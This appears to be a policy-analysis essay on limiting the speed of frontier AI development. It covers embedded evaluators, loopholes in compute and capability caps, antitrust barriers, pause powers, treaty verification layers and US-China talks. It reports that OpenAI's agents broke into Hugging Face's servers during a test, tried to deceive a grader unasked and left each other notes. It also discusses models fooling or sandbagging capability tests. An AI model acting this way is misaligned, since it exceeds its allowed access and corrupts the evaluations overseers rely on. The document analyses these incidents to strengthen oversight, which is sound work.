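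An evaluator inside OpenAI would have had at least three chances to notice the problem before the company resumed its tests in July: the late May sighting, the June alarm and the library's crash. If evaluators had had time to look into one in ten such warnings, chosen at random, they would have had a 27% chance of examining at least one of the three. With time for half of the warnings, the chance would have been 88%. A good evaluator would do better by starting with the most serious warnings, but only if she could see them all.

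OpenAI's current terms might not let her. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, while the July agents were taking a hacking test. Apollo has a better chance because it can examine some flagged behaviours and OpenAI's monitoring systems. Without access to Slack, neither would see a passing remark that agents were leaving each other notes. A long-term inspector might also see a pattern that investigators of a single incident would miss. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

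OpenAI's own staff understood the June alarm and still let the test continue, so an inspector would have needed to do more than notice the problem. As an outsider with no deadline to meet, she might have judged the alarm differently and taken her concerns to the executives or the board committee. She would have had two weeks to do this before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI could still have overruled her.

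## Enforcing a limit on speed between companies and between states

An evaluator with full access and an official to report to would still need to know what to check. An AI company can get faster in several ways at once, and a rule that limits one of them may not limit the others. Companies that agreed on such a rule might be breaking the law, and rival states would need a way to catch each other cheating.

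### What the limit would apply to

In Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries agree on limits, which could take several forms. According to Holland & Knight, an American law firm, he mentions that a model that can do something dangerous, such as break into software at a given success rate, might have to pass alignment checks before its developer takes it further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training run they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. Chan and colleagues suggest another limit, on how much capabilities may increase within a given period.

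Each of these limits has a loophole:

| What the rule limits | Example | How a company could obey it and still speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No training run above a set size | Write better software, or do more post-training on an existing model |
| Capability scores | No more than a set gain each year | Make models score low on the official tests, or keep the best one untested |
| AI's share of research | People do at least half of the work | Hire people to approve the agents' work without reading it |
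| Internal use | A 90-day wait before a new model does research | Call the new model an update, or make each new model a bigger step |

Computing power is the easiest to measure because it depends on chips and electricity, but a cap on it leaks badly. Software efficiency has recently doubled about every 4.5 months, according to the estimate that Chan and colleagues use in their worked example. Each doubling lets a company get the same result from half the computing. After t months under a fixed cap, its software is therefore 2^(t/4.5) times as efficient:

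| Time under a fixed cap | Gain from software | Cap that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 2-fold | 50% of the original |
| 9 months | 4-fold | 25% |
| 18 months | 16-fold | 6.25% |
| 36 months | 256-fold | 0.4% |

A fixed cap would still slow progress. Suppose that without it, companies would quadruple their training compute every year. Over 18 months, compute would grow 8-fold. Combined with the 16-fold gain from software, that makes a 128-fold increase, or seven doublings. The cap removes three of the seven, so progress continues at a little over half its old pace. That might satisfy someone who only wants half speed, but the slowdown won't last if AI research speeds itself up.

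The leak could also be smaller than these figures suggest, because some software improvements work only with a lot of computing power. Regulators could lower the cap as software improves, but they would have to know how fast it is improving, and the companies hold that information. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express.

Limits on capability scores are closer to what people worry about. But developers can't test a model until they have trained it, and models may learn to fool the test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent much of their effort trying to deceive a grader, although nobody had asked them to. A company with a reason to want low scores would make this problem worse.

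A waiting period limits how many new generations of models a company can use in its research each year, but not how much each generation improves on the last. A 90-day wait after each model would allow about four generations a year, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try would allow about 26. If the company saves up its improvements and releases them into its research all at once, four generations may take it as far as 26 would have.

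The best choice is probably a cap on computing power that decreases on a fixed schedule, with embedded evaluators watching the other three measures. Outsiders could check the cap without much help from the company, and the evaluators might notice if the cap stopped working.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or produce less, are illegal per se, meaning a court won't consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a plain restriction of output, in which case a safety argument probably wouldn't make it legal.

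Safety might not be a good defence under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held, in effect, that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public. AI companies that want to slow down because racing is dangerous are making a similar argument.

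Lawyers disagree about whether AI companies could agree to slow down without breaking antitrust law. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French news report, cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Lawrence argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects such agreements. Under this doctrine, a restriction can be lawful if it is a subordinate part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by asking for the slowdown itself, when they could have announced joint work on safety protocols and let slower releases follow from it.

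A lawful joint project may not protect companies that make an unlawful agreement as part of it. European carmakers worked together lawfully on technology to clean exhaust fumes, but the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for also agreeing not to clean the fumes better than the law required. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies would be holding back a danger rather than a safeguard, but both cases involve agreements not to improve a product as fast as possible.

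Companies can already cooperate on some safety work:

- **Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, anyone who sues successfully gets ordinary damages instead of triple. However, the Act generally doesn't cover terms that restrict the members' other research, and a pacing agreement is mostly such a term.
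- **Small ventures.** Federal guidelines from 2000 presumed that a research venture was lawful if at least three independent rivals outside it could do comparable work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks the agencies to restore this rule. It would not help much with pacing, since an agreement that left out three capable rivals would hardly slow the frontier.
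- **Security warnings.** A 2014 policy statement allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". But a favourable answer binds only the department, so customers can still sue.

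Four subscribers to AI services already filed a proposed class action in September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs will have trouble proving an agreement, because the executives endorsed slowing down without specifying a rate and most of the companies kept releasing models. A signed pacing agreement would remove that difficulty.

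### What a waiver would have to say

In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and needed no waiver to talk. Both may be right, because companies can probably discuss safety legally but may well break the law if they agree on a speed. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption, which would permit a coordinated slowdown.

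To work, an antitrust waiver would have to be an act of Congress, since an agency's promise not to sue doesn't stop private lawsuits. The act would need to name what companies may agree on, such as a waiting period or a cap on training compute, and leave agreements on prices, wages and customers illegal. Evaluators or an agency would collect each company's data and tell its rivals only whether it had complied. Otherwise the companies would learn one another's plans, which antitrust law tries to prevent. The waiver should expire unless Congress renews it, and agreements under it should not shut out new companies.

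Mondaq advises companies that cooperate on safety to keep making their own decisions. This is sound legal advice for most safety work, but it can't apply to pacing, which is meant to prevent each company from deciding its speed alone. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", a statement that Lawfare discusses as an antitrust problem. Making the offer depend on what rivals do is the right strategy in the game between two companies, but it also worries competition lawyers.

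Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. Congress could avoid the need for an exemption by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey the same law aren't making an agreement with each other. A law would also bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement.

The White House accord shows that companies can agree on oversight when the government brings them together, but none of the published milestones limits how fast they develop AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to aim for an independent board committee to review each company's compliance by 31 January 2027.

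### A power to pause research

A government that set a limit would need a way to stop a company that broke it. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing only the research workloads, which would spare a data centre's other users.

A large training run is fairly easy to pause. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and engineers regularly save copies from which they can restart it. Research agents are harder to pause. They may send their requests to the same model, on the same machines, as a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet, and an operator that rents out the machines may not be able to tell the requests apart. The AI company would have to label its research jobs in advance and ideally run them on separate machines, and someone would have to check the labels. Chan and colleagues also propose that certain automated research systems run only on isolated networks, which would make them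 easier to find and stop.

A government could also use this power to favour one company, which would matter more the faster research moves. At the recent rate of software progress, pausing every other company for three months would make the favoured company's software about 1.6 times as efficient as its rivals'. If software efficiency were doubling every two weeks, as it does near the end of the worked example, the advantage would be about 64-fold, and the rivals might never catch up.

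This danger is plausible. Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that a proposal for an industry self-regulatory body failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned the president. Similar lobbying could perhaps determine whose research gets paused.

Lawmakers could make the power to order a pause harder to abuse by writing the conditions for a pause into law and applying them to every developer above a published size, including any government project. An order against a single company should require evidence of a breach or an incident there, expire within days unless a judge extends it, and become public soon afterwards. A judge might wrongly lift a justified pause, but the company's evaluators would be monitoring it when it restarted. Without this power, the government would have to improvise, as it did with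 Anthropic's models in June.

### Treaties that limited what could be counted

Amodei's third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, mainly China. Sinha describes four ascending levels of this cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, and places the speed limit on recursive self-improvement at the third. Amodei models that limit on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

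Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure how fast an AI is improving itself. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. He also points to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The treaty allowed underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

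Later events support his argument. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and eventually carried out more than they had before the treaty. In AI, a cap on chips could similarly lead each country to put its effort into software that the other can't see.

But arms control did eventually go beyond satellite monitoring. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and checked what came through the gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. States can therefore agree to let rivals inspect sensitive sites, though the United States and the Soviet Union took about four decades from the start of their nuclear rivalry to do so.

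Cheating on an AI treaty by hiding chips would also become more rewarding over time, unlike hiding missiles, because better software lets the same chips do more. Suppose a country hides 5% of its research chips. If software improves 16-fold in 18 months, the hidden chips can then do 80% of what the country's whole stock could do at the start (0.05 × 16). So inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites, even if nobody built any new ones.

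### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks on compliance. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Chan and colleagues cite the paper among the work that governments could build on. The table illustrates how six such layers might work and what could defeat them.

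| Layer | How it might work | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip keeps a signed record of what it has run and where it is | Tampering, or a secret flaw in the design |
| Device on the network | It records traffic between chips, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether it matches the declared job | Chips that nobody declared |
| Sensor near the chip | It measures power use, which can differ between training and answering customers | Software that makes one job look like the other |
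| Whistleblowers | An engineer reports a secret training run in return for protection or a reward | Fear of punishment, above all in a police state |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff separately and compare their answers | Coached answers |
| Intelligence services | Each side watches the other's building sites, power supply and chip purchases | Good secrecy, or chips in a third country |

With six layers, each can be fairly weak. If each had only a 40% chance of catching a secret training run, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of all six missing it would be less than 5% (0.6^6). But if one flaw disabled the three technical layers together, the chance of the other three missing it would be about 22%, so much depends on whether the layers are independent. China might reasonably suspect that American chips have a back door, and the United States might suspect the same of Chinese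 chips.

The layers of enforcement that rely on people also get weaker as AI takes over research. If a secret project that once needed 500 engineers can be run by 20 people with several thousand AI agents, it has only 20 possible whistleblowers instead of 500, and the company can choose those 20 for their loyalty.

A chip's location may also give a false idea of who is using it. Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries' data centres, and the Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A treaty that counted only the chips inside each country would miss the computing power that its companies rent abroad.

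Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or still needs serious testing. They also designed the system for work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so smaller sites could escape it. Even if everything works, the system would verify only how countries use their chips. Nobody has built the instrument that Amodei's speed limit needs, so a treaty would probably have to limit computing power and lower the limit regularly. Governments could pay for the missing research before they agree on a treaty, because most of it would take years and wouldn't commit them to anything.

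### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, proposed that states could restrain each other without a treaty. They call their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. thezvi examines the plan in detail in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*.

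Hendrycks and colleagues expect training superintelligence to become so expensive that only huge and obvious facilities can do it. A rival that felt threatened could respond with cyberattacks or covert sabotage and, as a last resort, missiles. Because any single rival could stop an attempt, no state would gain by making one. The researchers think this situation will arise by default, but they want governments to make it more stable. States would build data centres away from cities, agree on which projects are threatening, set out clear steps of escalation and allow AI-assisted inspections. They would also keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

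thezvi objects that deterrence works only if everyone believes in it. A government would have to believe that its rival takes superintelligence seriously, would notice an attempt, and would risk war to stop it. History gives little reason for such confidence. North Korea bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and it was right. A nuclear test is also much easier to recognise than the approach of superintelligence. And sabotage might delay a project by only a few months.

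Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM would always be somewhat unstable. A defender could add that even an uncertain threat might make a government hesitate, and that the plan doesn't require rivals to trust each other. thezvi agrees that having the option ready would be useful.

Automated research creates a harder problem for MAIM. If the decisive progress comes from software, a state may not need a conspicuous new facility. Its rival would see a familiar data centre using about as much power as before, and would have to decide whether to attack based only on suspicion. It might fail to attack when it should, or start a war by attacking a data centre that was only running chatbots. Inspections would reduce both risks, but a state that accepts inspectors has already agreed to much of what a treaty would require. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments at least clarify whether and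 how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research, so that nobody has to guess during a crisis.

### AI 2040 and where to begin

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, presents a negotiated alternative, an international effort to control the pace of frontier AI development as part of a larger set of policies. In the scenario, countries coordinate with each other before they regulate much at home.

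The obvious objection to this plan is that the leaders who would have to start it don't want to. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A plan that depends on a treaty as its first step can't start while he holds that view.

The AI Futures Project's own reply, in *How to pace the US frontier*, is that the United States could start by controlling when its companies develop models above a given level of capability, and try to extend the system to other countries later. The project also argues that weaker American models would slow Chinese companies too, because those companies use distillation to learn from American models.

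Starting at home would also let American regulators find out which limits companies can evade, and test inspection methods on companies that have to comply, before asking a rival power to accept the same limits and inspections. But if China did not slow down in the meantime, the United States would lose part of its lead before negotiations began. A modest limit is therefore a better first step than a halt, because it would give up little of that lead.

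### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At the White House in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had done the preparatory work.

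ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a breakthrough.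 No separate formal session of the dialogue appears to have taken place by early December.

| Subject | What existed by early December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | An agreement to set up a direct channel | A public definition of an incident that either side must report |
| Testing models | A plan to exchange methods | Common standards, or access to each other's models |
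| Military use | An understanding that Bessent described on television | A written text and any means of checking it |
| Speed of development | Nothing | Everything |

The incident channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But US officials could give that explanation only if they knew what had happened. In July, OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible, so if a Chinese minister had called about such a break-in on the second day, US officials would not yet have known the cause.
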